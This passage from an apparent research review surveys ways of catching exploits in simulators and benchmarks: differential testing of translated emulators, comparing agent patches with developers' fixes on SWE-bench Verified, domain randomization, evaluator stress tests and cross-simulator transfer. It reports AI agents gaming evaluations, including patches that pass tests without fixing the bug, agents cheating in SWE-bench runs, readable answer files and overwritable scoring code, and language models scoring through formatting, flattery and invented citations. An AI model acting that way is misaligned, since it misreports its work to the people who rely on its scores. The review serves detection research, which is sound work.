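The translation process makes the new implementation less independent of the original at almost every step. The prompts include the original source code and ask for tests based on the original's outputs. If PyBoy calculates something wrongly, the new emulator must make the same mistake to pass. HalfCheetah's first contact method, which treated the ground as a stiff spring, might have been a useful check on MJX because it approximated contact differently. The final version uses the same contact formulation and numerical precision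 as MJX, so an exploit of MJX's contact handling would very probably work in it too.

The agent translated the JAX version of the card game from the Python version, and the tests compared the two. The card game had the best chance of an independent check, because a second program written directly from the published rules might have exposed mistakes in the first.

When a new implementation replaces an old one, the aim is to keep the old behaviour. McKeeman describes using differential testing this way when retiring an old compiler. The comparison flags every new result that differs from the old one, even if the new result is correct, because existing customers rely on the old behaviour.

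The comparison does protect against bugs that the translation introduces. Researchers will do most of their training in the fast version, where a policy could learn to exploit an error that the original doesn't have. Such a policy should score lower when they run it in the original after training.

### Comparing an agent's patch with the developers' own

The method also works on coding benchmarks, because a project's developers have usually fixed the bug themselves. Their patch and the agent's patch are two implementations of the same repair. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) compared 877 agent patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests with the developers' patches. The agent patches came from three coding tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

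SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. Wang, Pradel and Liu first ran every test file in each project and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something else. Without these patches, the tools' scores would fall by 4.5 percentage points on average.

Next they built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which the two patches behave differently. It traces the project's existing tests to find functions that lead into the changed code. It then prompts a language model with both patches to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each candidate test 20 times with each patch to discard tests whose results vary by chance.

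PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. In one case, a mathematics library wrongly rejected valid coordinates as imaginary when a certain option was off. The developers corrected the check. CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever the option was off, which stopped the false errors but also let the library accept coordinates that really were imaginary. SWE-bench's tests did not include imaginary coordinates, so they did not detect this.

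A difference didn't always mean the agent was wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, mostly because the bug report didn't specify the correct behaviour where the patches differed. In two of the four correct cases, the difference came from changes in the developers' patch that were unrelated to the bug.

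From this sample they estimate that 11% of the passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points (the abstract gives 6.2). This estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, and counting all of them would raise it to about 31%. The true figure is probably much closer to 11%, since many of the undecided differences are details that a user might never notice.

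Half of the 22 incorrect patches had passed every developer test in the project, so the comparison found errors that running all of those tests did not. PatchDiff used a small model, GPT-4o mini, and a patch may still be wrong even if PatchDiff found no difference.

Few of these patches look like deliberate exploits, and the tools had no access to the tests their patches had to pass. But the patches affect the score as an exploit would, because they are counted as repairs without fixing the bug. An agent trained on such tests would be rewarded for skipping the check just as it would for correcting it.

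### One coding agent in several sandboxes

Comparing patches tests only what the agent produced and misses how it behaved along the way. To find exploits of the sandbox itself, one would run the same coding agent on the same tasks in several sandboxes built by separate teams. As of late 2026, no published study seems to do this, though several projects come close.

Some projects rerun the agent's work in a clean copy of the sandbox. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software for deployment, collects only the files that the task asks for and destroys the agent's environment, along with any other changes the agent made, including tampering. It then applies the files in a fresh sandbox and runs hidden checks there. *BenchMeUp* (2026), a system in which agents construct new benchmarks, replays the agent's scripts in a fresh container. In 108 of 198 cases, a stage that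 had worked in the agent's container failed in the new one, usually for an innocent reason, such as relying on something the agent had installed earlier and forgotten to include. A clean copy has the same design as the original, so it also has any flaws in that design.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers ports of many agent benchmarks to a common framework, and checks that each port matches the original. It reports several recurring problems, including answer files that the agent could read and scoring code that it could overwrite. The usual check, which submits a known correct solution and confirms that it passes, doesn't reveal such tampering because it typically bypasses the part of the scoring that an agent would attack. According to the paper, only reading the transcripts or comparing the scores with independent human judgements exposes the inflated results. A port that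 faithfully matched an original with one of these flaws would have the same flaw.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, repaired them and compared the scores of 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, while the ranking of the agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). The defects had evidently lowered scores more than they had raised them. Again, the second version is a repaired copy of the first, so comparing the two can only reveal flaws that the auditors had already noticed.

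Results can also differ between sandboxes when nothing is wrong with the tasks or the agent. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of computing resources. The scores at the two extremes were 6 percentage points apart. Some extra capacity mostly prevented spurious crashes, but larger amounts let agents solve tasks they otherwise could not. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench set its time, processor and memory limits by running the tasks with ample resources, then choosing limits high enough not to affect the results.

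An agent's score varies from run to run, even in a single sandbox. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) examines whether a local set-up reproduces the results of one hosted scoring service. It therefore repeats sessions with the same agent on the same tasks to measure the run-to-run variation.

In its logs for SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that agents had cheated successfully in about 0.3% of runs. Differences of several points between the average scores from two sandboxes would easily hide exploits this rare. A comparison would have to go task by task, with enough repeated runs of each task to distinguish an exploit that stopped working from a chance failure.

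## Varying a single simulator

Writing a second simulator takes a lot of work, so robotics researchers more often keep the one they have and change its settings. Domain randomization varies the settings during training, so the policies that score best are those that work across a range of values. These policies should also be more likely to work on a real robot, where nobody knows the exact values.

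First, the researchers choose which parameters to vary, such as masses, friction coefficients and motor delays, and give each one a range or a probability distribution. At the start of an episode, the program draws a value for every parameter. These values, written together as $\xi$, define one simulated world. The policy acts in that world until the episode ends, and then the program draws another. Training adjusts the policy's own parameters $\theta$ to maximise

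$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[J(\theta, \xi)],$$

where $J(\theta, \xi)$ is the policy's average return in world $\xi$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}$ is the average over all the worlds that the program might draw. In the usual version the policy does not receive $\xi$ as an input, so it has to do well without being told which world it is in.

### The envelope of noise

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, worked out much of this before deep learning. Jakobi divides a simulation into a "base set" and "implementation aspects". The base set consists of the interactions between robot and surroundings that the programmer deliberately models because the robot needs them for its task. Implementation aspects have no basis in reality and are present only because the program must contain something in order to run. An exploitable bug is an implementation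 aspect in this sense.

Jakobi's method randomly varies both the base set and the implementation aspects from one trial to the next. It varies the base set slightly, so that successful controllers can tolerate errors in the model. It varies the implementation aspects so much that no controller can score reliably by using them. The hypothesis is that a controller that scores well on every trial will work on the real robot, however crude the simulation.

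The first test used a Khepera, a wheeled robot about 6 cm across, in a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side of the corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. The simulation was about 300 lines of code and had no junction. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second one, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze had an opening. Jakobi therefore made the simulated sensors unreliable near that part of the wall. They returned high values in some trials and low or random values in others, and the controllers evolved to ignore them. Evolution took about four hours on a workstation, compared with an estimated 17 months on a real robot. The resulting controller completed all 60 trials in the real maze, in corridors of three widths.

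In the second test, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and not a white square, under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Controllers that had evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps. (The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because Jakobi also switched to a different kind of neural network after the original kind failed to cope with the randomized simulation.)

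The camera simulation varied how it generated brightness values as well as the values themselves. Under the lamps, a point on the black wall could have any brightness from 0 to 13, and a point on a white shape 14 or 15. In each trial, the program chose whether brightness within these ranges changed over time, changed as the robot turned, or stayed constant. These are in effect three small implementations of the same rule, so a controller that depended on a quirk of one would have failed in the others. Domain randomization of physics usually varies only the parameters of one program, although a few teams now train across several physics engines.

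Controllers can exploit randomness itself. In a 1995 experiment, Jakobi and two colleagues added more noise to a simulation than the real robot experienced. The noise was present in every trial, and controllers evolved that used it to score well but failed on the robot. The later method therefore varies the amount of noise between trials.

Jakobi says the hardest part is identifying the implementation aspects, since many are accidental and hard to spot. This is a serious limitation for bugs, because programmers normally fix the ones they know about and can't deliberately randomize the rest.

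### From object detectors to robot hands

Domain randomization became popular about twenty years later. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector for robot grasping on many variants of a simulated scene, and it then worked on images from a real camera. In 2018 OpenAI used randomized simulations to train a robot hand to turn a cube in its fingers. In 2019 it trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using a program that automatically widened the randomization ranges as the policy improved.

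Other researchers changed how the program chooses the worlds. One group adjusted the distributions using measurements from the real robot. Another trained a second agent to disturb the first. This can produce very robust policies, but it can also make the task impossible to learn. Randomization is now a common option in training software such as *UniLab*.

### Why scores in sampled worlds are too high

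A training run can sample only finitely many worlds, and a policy's score in those worlds tends to overstate how well it will do in others. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this simulation optimization bias in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose the program draws $n$ worlds, $\xi_1$ to $\xi_n$. A policy's average score in them is

$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i).$$

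For a policy chosen in advance, this estimate is correct on average. Training, however, looks for the policy with the highest $\hat J_n$, and so favours policies that happen to suit these particular worlds. In the sample, the winner scores at least as well as the policy that is best over all worlds, because that policy was also available and training preferred the winner. Averaging over all the samples that the program might have drawn gives the bias:

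$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[J(\theta, \xi)] \ge 0.$$

The first term is the score the winners appear to earn, and the second is the best score any policy can actually earn over all worlds. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus, doesn't know which, and wants to fly as low as possible. The only choice is how far to extend the spring, $\theta$. The height reached is

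$$h = \frac{k(\theta - x)^2}{2mg},$$

where $k$ is the spring's stiffness, $x$ its pre-extension, $g$ the planet's gravity and $m$ the passenger's mass (1 kg, so a small passenger). On Mars $k$ is 1,000 N/m, $x$ is 0.5 m and $g$ is 3.71 m/s². On Venus they are 3,000, 1.5 and 8.87. The planet is Venus 70% of the time. The best extension is about 1.25 m, which gives an average height of 30.1 m.

Someone who sampled only Venus would set the spring to 1.5 m and expect to stay on the ground. On Mars, the same setting gives a flight of 135 m. The table shows the average results for larger samples. The paper reports the bias for 30 worlds, and the other values follow from its formula.

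| Worlds sampled | Average height in the sample (m) | Average height over all worlds (m) | Bias (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.8 | 30.1 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 45.5 | 14.4 |
| 30 | 29.2 | 31.1 | 0.9 |

With 30 worlds, the passenger flies about 1.8 m higher than the sample suggested. This gap is twice the bias because the bias compares the sample score with the score of the best possible policy, and the chosen policy is slightly worse than that. Real training algorithms also miss the optimum. When Muratore and colleagues added a random error with a standard deviation of 15 cm to the chosen extension, the passenger flew about 4.2 m higher than under the best possible policy, so imprecise training mattered more than the limited sample in this example.

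### When to stop training

Nobody can calculate the bias directly for a real task, because that would require the best policy over infinitely many worlds. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much a policy loses to policies that trained in other worlds. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works as follows:

1. Draw a set of worlds, five at first, and train a candidate policy in them.
2. Draw a fresh set of worlds and continue training a copy of the candidate there. The result is a reference policy that suits the fresh worlds. Do this 20 times.
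3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the reference policy's own worlds, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference policy scores.
4. Average these gaps, and use 1,000 random resamples of them to calculate an upper limit on the average, with a confidence level of about 95%.
5. Stop if the limit is no higher than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of worlds and start again with a new candidate.

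A candidate that overfits its own worlds will perform much worse than the reference policies in theirs, so the algorithm will reject it. In theory the test is conservative: it overestimates the performance gap on average, because each reference policy benefits from fitting its own small sample.

In practice the gap can also be too small, because the reference policies come from the same imperfect training algorithm. If that algorithm finds only mediocre policies, the candidate will look good beside them. When the candidate beats a reference policy, SPOTA looks for a better one among the other 19 and counts the gap as zero if it finds none. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since every round requires 21 training runs and produces only one policy to use.

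The guarantee covers new worlds from the same distribution. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure the real robot falls within that distribution.

### Two balancing machines

They tested the method on two laboratory machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate with two motors to keep a ball at its centre, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. For the Ball-Balancer, the program varied 21 parameters, including gravity, which had a standard deviation of 20%. This wide variation was meant to make the policy robust, and presumably didn't reflect real uncertainty about gravity.

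SPOTA was compared with two baselines. The first was EPOpt, an older randomization method that concentrates on the worlds where the policy does worst. The second was PPO, a standard training algorithm, run in a single world with the manufacturer's parameter values. SPOTA also used PPO for its training runs, so the main difference from the second baseline was the randomization.

The single-world policies solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the real machines in 38 of 40 Ball-Balancer runs and all 10 Cart-Pole runs. The policies from SPOTA and EPOpt succeeded in most of their real runs. Since EPOpt also worked, the experiment is good evidence for randomization but provides little evidence on whether SPOTA's stopping rule adds anything.

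These failures probably came from fitting one set of simulator parameters too closely, which can happen without a bug, although Muratore and colleagues introduce the problem as training that exploits errors in a simulator. When they changed one parameter at a time in simulation, the single-world policies were more sensitive than the others to several parameters, including friction. They suggest that the friction value may explain the failure on the real Ball-Balancer, though they did not test this.

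All the policies had more trouble with the real Cart-Pole than with the Ball-Balancer. Muratore and colleagues blame a worn plastic gear, whose effects the simulator did not model. Randomizing the simulator's existing parameters could not add those effects, although it might produce a policy robust enough to cope with them.

### Bugs that survive every draw

Simulation optimization bias can be zero even when the simulator has a serious bug. Both terms in its definition come from the same program, so an error that affects every world affects both terms.

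Suppose the catapult program recorded any height above 300 m as zero, much as Feldt's braking simulator did with large forces. A spring extension of 3 m would then score a perfect zero in every world, although the real flights would reach about 840 m on Mars and 380 m on Venus. The best height in any sample would be zero, and so would the best average over infinitely many worlds, so the bias would be exactly zero. SPOTA would accept this policy too, because no reference policy can beat a perfect score.

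Randomization averages the error $e_A$ over many settings of implementation A, so it reduces only errors that are confined to a few settings.

Randomizing the simulator's parameters would probably not have eliminated Sims's twitching swimmers. Varying the water's resistance might have slowed them, but the simulator's Euler method would still have added energy to fast oscillations. It does so at any time step, so some fast enough twitch would probably still have worked even with a randomized step. Randomization would have even less effect on a scoring program that counts the wrong thing, since no physical parameter changes what it counts.

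Some exploits depend on the simulator's settings. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, hiders pushed ramps through a wall, which may have worked only when contacts had a particular softness. Varying the softness might have made the exploit unreliable.

But training maximises the average return, so it can still favour an unreliable exploit that scores highly enough when it works. The Q\*bert exploit failed in 22 of 30 runs. If the other eight each scored about a million points, the average was around 270,000, more than ten times the previous best score. A method like EPOpt would probably resist such exploits better, since an exploit that fails in most draws does badly in the worst ones. Muratore and colleagues found that EPOpt's focus on the worst draws somewhat reduced its performance in ordinary ones.

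Policies with memory are a further difficulty because they can estimate the friction from their first few movements and adjust their behaviour. This is useful on a real robot, but it could also let a policy adapt an exploit to each new simulated world.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Randomization during training reduces the reward from some exploits, but it doesn't show whether the finished policy uses one. A tester can check this by holding the policy fixed and changing the conditions under which it earns its score. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) proposes a general version of this method, called the Evaluator Stress Test.

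The test makes two kinds of change. One kind alters features that an agent might exploit while leaving the quality of its work the same. The other alters the work itself and leaves the exploitable features alone. For a language model's answer, the first might turn paragraphs into bullet points, and the second might paraphrase the text in the same layout. Write $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ for the average fall in score after each kind of change. The test calculates

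$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{exploit}}}{\Delta_{\text{exploit}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and flags the answer if $G$ is above a threshold, usually 0.6.

Akter and colleagues compare two answers that a language-model judge rated 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10, and that people rated 5.1 and 7.9. For the answer people preferred, $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ was 0.08 and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ was 0.15, so $G$ is about 0.35 and the answer passes. For the other, the values were 0.31 and −0.12, so $G$ is about 1.6 and the test rightly flags the answer. They say that $G$ always lies between 0 and 1, but this isn't true when changing the content raises the score.

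In reinforcement learning, the exploitable features include physics parameters, boundary conditions and sensor noise. The single-world balancing policies were sensitive to changes in physics, and overfitting is enough to explain this. An agent whose high reward disappears after a slight change in the physics was therefore not necessarily exploiting a simulation bug, although Akter and colleagues conclude that it was.

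### What the reported rates measure

The headline results for reinforcement learning are a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that really contained an exploit, and recall is the share of episodes with exploits that the system flagged. Akter and colleagues attribute these rates to the Evaluator Stress Test, but their appendices show that they belong to a group of six other detectors:

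- Two compare the reward with a separate measure of how well the agent did the intended task.
- One looks for unusual patterns in the rewards, and another for unusual sequences of actions.
- One flags scores far outside the normal range.
- One checks whether anything has tampered with the reward calculation.

As the paper describes them, none of the six changes the simulator and reruns the policy, so the rates are not evidence that perturbing the physics exposes exploits.

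*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier preprint by the same three people, gives identical rates and describes the same six detectors. The rates come only from 2,156 episodes that three experts had labelled, although a reader could easily take them to cover all 15,247 training episodes mentioned in the abstract. The other 13,091 were labelled only by the detectors' own votes, which Shihab and colleagues rightly did not use to measure accuracy. Both papers therefore report the same measurement on the same number of labelled episodes.

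The experts found exploits in 21.3% of the 2,156 episodes, or about 460. At the reported rates, the detectors would catch about 375 of these, miss about 85 and raise about 100 false alarms. The largest group of exploits, about 40%, was specification gaming, in which the agent satisfies the literal reward but not its purpose. A second simulator with the same reward would often reproduce that behaviour.

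The detector that flags extreme scores is the most relevant to simulator bugs. It had a precision of 75.1% and a recall of 79.8% on its own category. Its performance fell by 22% when Akter and colleagues moved it to a different type of environment, because normal scores and typical bugs differ between environments. They also examined 50 exploits that the system had missed, and 26% were new types involving bugs specific to one environment.

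The two detectors that compare reward with true performance contributed most to the overall result. Both need a trustworthy measure of whether the agent did the task, and a team that has one can recognise many exploits without a second simulator or a stress test.

The language-model experiments do test the perturbations themselves. Removing the stress test from a group of three detectors lowered the group's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. On its own, the test caught 76.4% of cases in which the model gained from formatting. Akter and colleagues also tried three kinds of gaming that don't depend on format: confident false statements, flattering agreement and invented citations. The test caught only 12% to 18% of these cases, because the answers kept their high scores after reformatting. Varying a simulator's settings has the same weakness if a fault in a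 shared contact solver or scoring program produces the same undeserved reward at every setting tested.

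## Moving trained policies from one simulator to another

Moving a trained policy to a simulator that other people wrote changes the code as well as the settings. Roboticists have done this since at least 2009, mostly to find policies that will work on a real robot and only incidentally to catch exploits. Several of their studies therefore include trials on real robots, which provide a result that doesn't come from a simulator.

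### Estimating where a simulator is wrong

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) argue that the best solutions found in simulation are often highly dynamic movements that depend on unrealistic physics. An engineer usually knows what a simulator models badly and avoids relying on it, but nothing stops an optimisation algorithm from exploiting those errors when they raise the score.

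The study used a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Its walking controller had two parameters, one for the angle around which the motors swing and one for the size of the swing. The score was the distance covered in 10 seconds. Over ten runs of evolution in simulation, the best controllers averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm on the robot. The distances on the robot had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some controllers must have transferred far better than others.

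With two parameters, Mouret and colleagues could explore the whole range, running 5,500 trials on the real robot and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated results had four main peaks, while the real ones had only one important peak. The areas where controllers covered more than 900 mm in simulation and in reality overlapped in one small zone. In another zone, the simulator gave high scores to controllers that hardly worked on the robot. Mouret and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the way the simulator handles slipping feet. This is ordinary inaccuracy rather than a coding bug, but evolution exploits both in the same way.

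A transferability function gives every controller a score for how closely the simulator predicts its real behaviour. Nobody can run thousands of robot trials for each new task, so the method estimates this function from about ten:

1. Evolve a population of 40 controllers in the simulator for 200 generations.
2. Every 20 generations, run the controller that differs most from the others on the real robot, and compare its path with the simulated one.
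3. Use these comparisons to predict the transferability of all the other controllers from their simulated behaviour (distance covered, average body height and final heading).
4. Select controllers on two objectives, simulated distance and predicted transferability.
5. At the end, take the controller that walks furthest in simulation among those above a chosen level of transferability.

The prediction in step 3 is a weighted average of the measured values. If the tested controllers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ have measured transferabilities $t_1, \dots, t_n$, a new controller $x$ gets

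$$\hat t(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{d(x, x_i)^k},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two behaviours and $k$ is a positive constant. A weighted average can't fall below the lowest value in it. A new kind of exploit therefore looks no worse than the worst controller already tested, until someone tries it on the robot. Testing the most unusual controller each time is a sensible way to limit this.

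The resulting controllers covered nearly the same distance on the robot as in the simulator. They also walked further on the robot than controllers from the four other methods compared, one of which evolved controllers directly on the robot with 20 trials. They did not reach the best possible distance, about 1,500 mm in both the simulator and reality, so the method gave up some performance in return for predictability. The problem was easy, as Mouret and colleagues say, with only two parameters and many good solutions.

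A second simulator could replace the robot. The search would avoid behaviour on which the two simulators disagree, including most exploits that depend on the first simulator's implementation. But it would also avoid good gaits that the second simulator simulates badly, and behaviour that exploits a flaw shared by both simulators would get a high transferability score.

### Scoring each controller in several engines

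Boeing and Bräunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, proposed running several simulators simultaneously during evolution. The method comes from Boeing's doctoral thesis, *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (2009). For the thesis, Boeing wrote software that runs one robot model in many physics engines. Boeing also tested thirteen engines on friction, collisions, stacking and other basics, and found that none performed adequately on everything.

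The idea automates Jakobi's envelope of noise by replacing hand-chosen randomization with differences between engines. For example, a walking controller might depend on the exact moment a foot touches the ground. In one engine this moment is always the same, but a different integration method or collision detector shifts it slightly, so a controller that has to work in every engine must tolerate the shift.

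Boeing states the underlying assumption that each engine matches reality more often than not. The argument also requires the engines to be wrong in different places.

The main test used Andy 2, a humanoid robot about 35 cm tall. Evolution ran for 500 generations with 100 controllers, and one run used four engines. Raw scores weren't comparable because the Novodex engine consistently allowed higher scores than the ODE engine, so Boeing rescaled each engine's scores using the mean and standard deviation of the previous generation, then added the results. A controller whose run ended early in any engine, for example because the robot fell, got a total of zero.

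The zero rule probably protects against exploits better than the sum does. Under the sum alone, a controller that scores five standard deviations above average in one engine and exactly average in the other three would beat a controller that scores one standard deviation above average in all four. The zero rule at least requires the exploiting controller to stay upright in all four. Ranking controllers by their worst engine would be stricter.

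Around generation 350, scores rose in three engines and fell in the fourth. Boeing offers two explanations, which could both be true. The fourth engine may have been inaccurate, or the other three may have shared an assumption, such as a collision detection method, that raised their scores for the same behaviour.

Before this, Boeing had evolved four gaits for an earlier robot in a single, very detailed simulator. Only two worked on the robot, and the better one averaged 4.1 steps before falling. According to the thesis, the controllers evolved in several engines outperformed those from previous approaches. Controllers for a wall-following underwater vehicle also performed better when evolved with several fluid models than with either of two models alone.

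This is decent evidence that evolving in several engines produces better controllers. It doesn't show how many exploits were removed, since a controller that tolerates small timing errors will do better on a robot even if no engine has a bug. Because the controllers evolved in every engine, only a robot or an engine left out of the evolution could provide an independent check.

### Keeping the second simulator for screening

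In *Bridging the Reality Gap*, Eaton (2016) evolved kicks for the Nao, a humanoid robot, in the simulator V-REP and used a second simulator, Webots, only to test them. Eaton then tried only the kicks that worked in Webots on the real robot. Eaton expected this test to filter out kicks that exploited a weakness of V-REP.

The two packages were reasonably independent. Webots uses the ODE physics engine. V-REP supports four engines, including ODE, but Eaton ran it on Bullet. The robot models were similar but not identical. V-REP's model had known errors in the centre of mass of some body parts, and Eaton expected Webots not to have exactly the same errors. A kick in which the robot stayed balanced only because of a misplaced centre of mass would be an implementation-dependent exploit.

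Each kick consisted of four poses for 24 joints, with a duration for each pose. If the robot stayed upright for $t$ seconds, up to a limit of five, and moved the ball forward by a distance $d$, the score was

$$f = 100\,t\,(1 + d).$$

Staying upright therefore earned points even if the ball did not move, and falling early reduced the value of a long kick.

To test the screening, Eaton randomly picked ten kicks from one run, each the best of its generation in V-REP. Eaton then ran all ten on the robot, including those that had failed in Webots.

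| Result in Webots | Kicks | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 stable kicks, 1 failure |
| Borderline (one fall, or marked instability) | 3 | 2 falls, 1 effective but shaky kick |
| Consistently unstable | 2 | 2 falls |

These results are in the expected direction, but ten cases are weak evidence. Four of the five kicks that were stable in Webots succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of such kicks from about 28% to over 99%. The comparison between groups depends on whether the shaky kick counts as a success. If it counts as a failure, all four successes came from the five kicks that were stable in Webots, which would happen by chance about 2.4% of the time (5 in 210). If it counts as a success, a split at least this favourable would happen by chance about 10% of the time.

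The kicks weren't independent either. They came from one evolving population in which the best individual always survived into the next generation, so some of the ten may have been closely related. To protect the robot, Eaton also ran it more slowly than the simulators, and found that slower movements transferred better. Some of the kicks that transferred might therefore have failed at full speed.

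Eaton did not investigate why those kicks failed, so it isn't clear that any of them exploited V-REP. During another kick, the real robot wobbled just before coming to rest, which suggests a flaw shared by both simulators. Eaton suspected that their friction values did not match the real floor, a mismatch that testing in Webots could not have revealed.

After the trial, Eaton would generally no longer consider trying a kick on the robot unless it had worked in both simulators. That is a sensible way to protect an expensive robot, but it means later trials would not show how many kicks that fail in Webots would work on the robot.

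### One hundred policies per setting

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) provide much more data in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, though without a robot. They took standard control tasks that already existed in more than one engine and trained 100 policies for each combination of task, engine and training algorithm, changing only the random seed. They ran every policy 100 times in each version of its task.

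One task was cart-pole, in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, with a maximum score of 200. The table gives average scores for policies trained with the PPO algorithm. The Gym version hard-codes the equations of motion instead of using a general physics engine.

| Trained in | Score in Bullet | Score in OpenAI Gym | Score in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 195 | 26 | 13 |
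| OpenAI Gym | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| ODE | 23 | 118 | 195 |

The top row shows that the policies trained in Bullet were nearly perfect there but failed in the other engines. (A score of 26 is about what random pushes achieve in Gym.) The policies trained in Gym and ODE did just as badly when they moved to Bullet, and they can't have learned to exploit an engine they had never run in. It is therefore more likely that the Bullet version is set up differently than that its policies had found a bug. The strength of a push might differ, for example, or the program might list the pole's angle where the others list the cart's position. Karten and colleagues' translated environments gave matching scores because a coding agent had built them to match, but nobody had done that for these versions.

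Other tasks gave lopsided results. In the next table, TD3, SAC, DDPG and PPO are training algorithms, and each cell gives a policy's average score in the engine where it was trained, followed by its score in the other engine. The double pendulum has two linked poles, and Ant is a four-legged walker.

| Task | Algorithm | Trained in Bullet, moved to MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo, moved to Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
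| Pendulum | TD3 | 182 → 2 | 199 → 112 |
| Pendulum | SAC | 153 → 2 | 199 → 130 |
| Pendulum | DDPG | 175 → 6 | 17 → 105 |
| Double pendulum | PPO | 1,855 → 95 | 1,709 → 1,141 |
| Double pendulum | DDPG | 1,488 → 112 | 1,762 → 401 |
| Ant | TD3 | 2,012 → −1,407 | 600 → 345 |
| Ant | SAC | 956 → −155 | 138 → 448 |

Policies trained in Bullet failed in MuJoCo every time, while policies trained in MuJoCo usually kept a good part of their score in Bullet. Many exploitable bugs in Bullet could explain this pattern, but so could easier Bullet versions of the tasks, since a policy that works on a hard version of a task will often work on an easy one.

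The results for the DDPG pendulum policies favour the second explanation. Policies trained in MuJoCo averaged only 17 there but 105 in Bullet. They had never trained in Bullet, so they could not have learned a trick that works only there. The Bullet pendulum must be easier to control or give higher rewards for the same behaviour. The SAC policies for Ant also did better in Bullet than in the simulator they were trained in, although the Ant reward may differ between the versions.

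For Ant, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trace the failure to a difference in observations. Most of the observation values in the Bullet version are dummies, while MuJoCo fills all of them with real data. A network trained in Bullet therefore receives inputs in MuJoCo that it never learned to use, which is enough to explain why it falls over even if there is no physics bug.

Successful transfers need to be interpreted with the same care. On half cheetah, a running task, the move from MuJoCo to Bullet was counted as a success, but the policies trained in MuJoCo averaged below −1,000 in MuJoCo itself. They couldn't run before the transfer, so they had little performance to lose when the engine changed.

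The 100 seeds also show why testing one policy isn't enough. The cart-pole policies trained in ODE all scored almost the same in ODE, with an average of 195 and a standard deviation of about 10. In Gym their standard deviation was 66, with most scoring about 200 and others far less. A researcher who tested only one policy could have concluded either that the two versions were equivalent or that they were badly mismatched.

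The direction of transfer also mattered in a study with small self-driving vehicles. According to Duckietown's *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles*, training in the detailed simulator CARLA and testing in the simpler Duckietown simulator gave a useful estimate of real performance, while the reverse was much less useful. Even in the better direction, the second simulator was not reliable enough to replace tests on the real vehicle.

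### Training in three simulators at once

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses several engines during training, but with deep reinforcement learning and a full-size task. It trains one policy for a humanoid robot in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis in parallel. A software layer translates between the simulators so that observations, actions and rewards have the same form and meaning in all three. This removes the kind of mismatch that probably spoiled the cart-pole comparison.

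The policies learned to imitate 14 recorded human motions. A run failed if at any moment the robot's body was, on average, more than half a metre from the recorded motion. Lei and colleagues then tested the policies in MuJoCo, which they had left out of training. The table shows success rates.

| Trained in | IsaacGym | IsaacSim | MuJoCo (never used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
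| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

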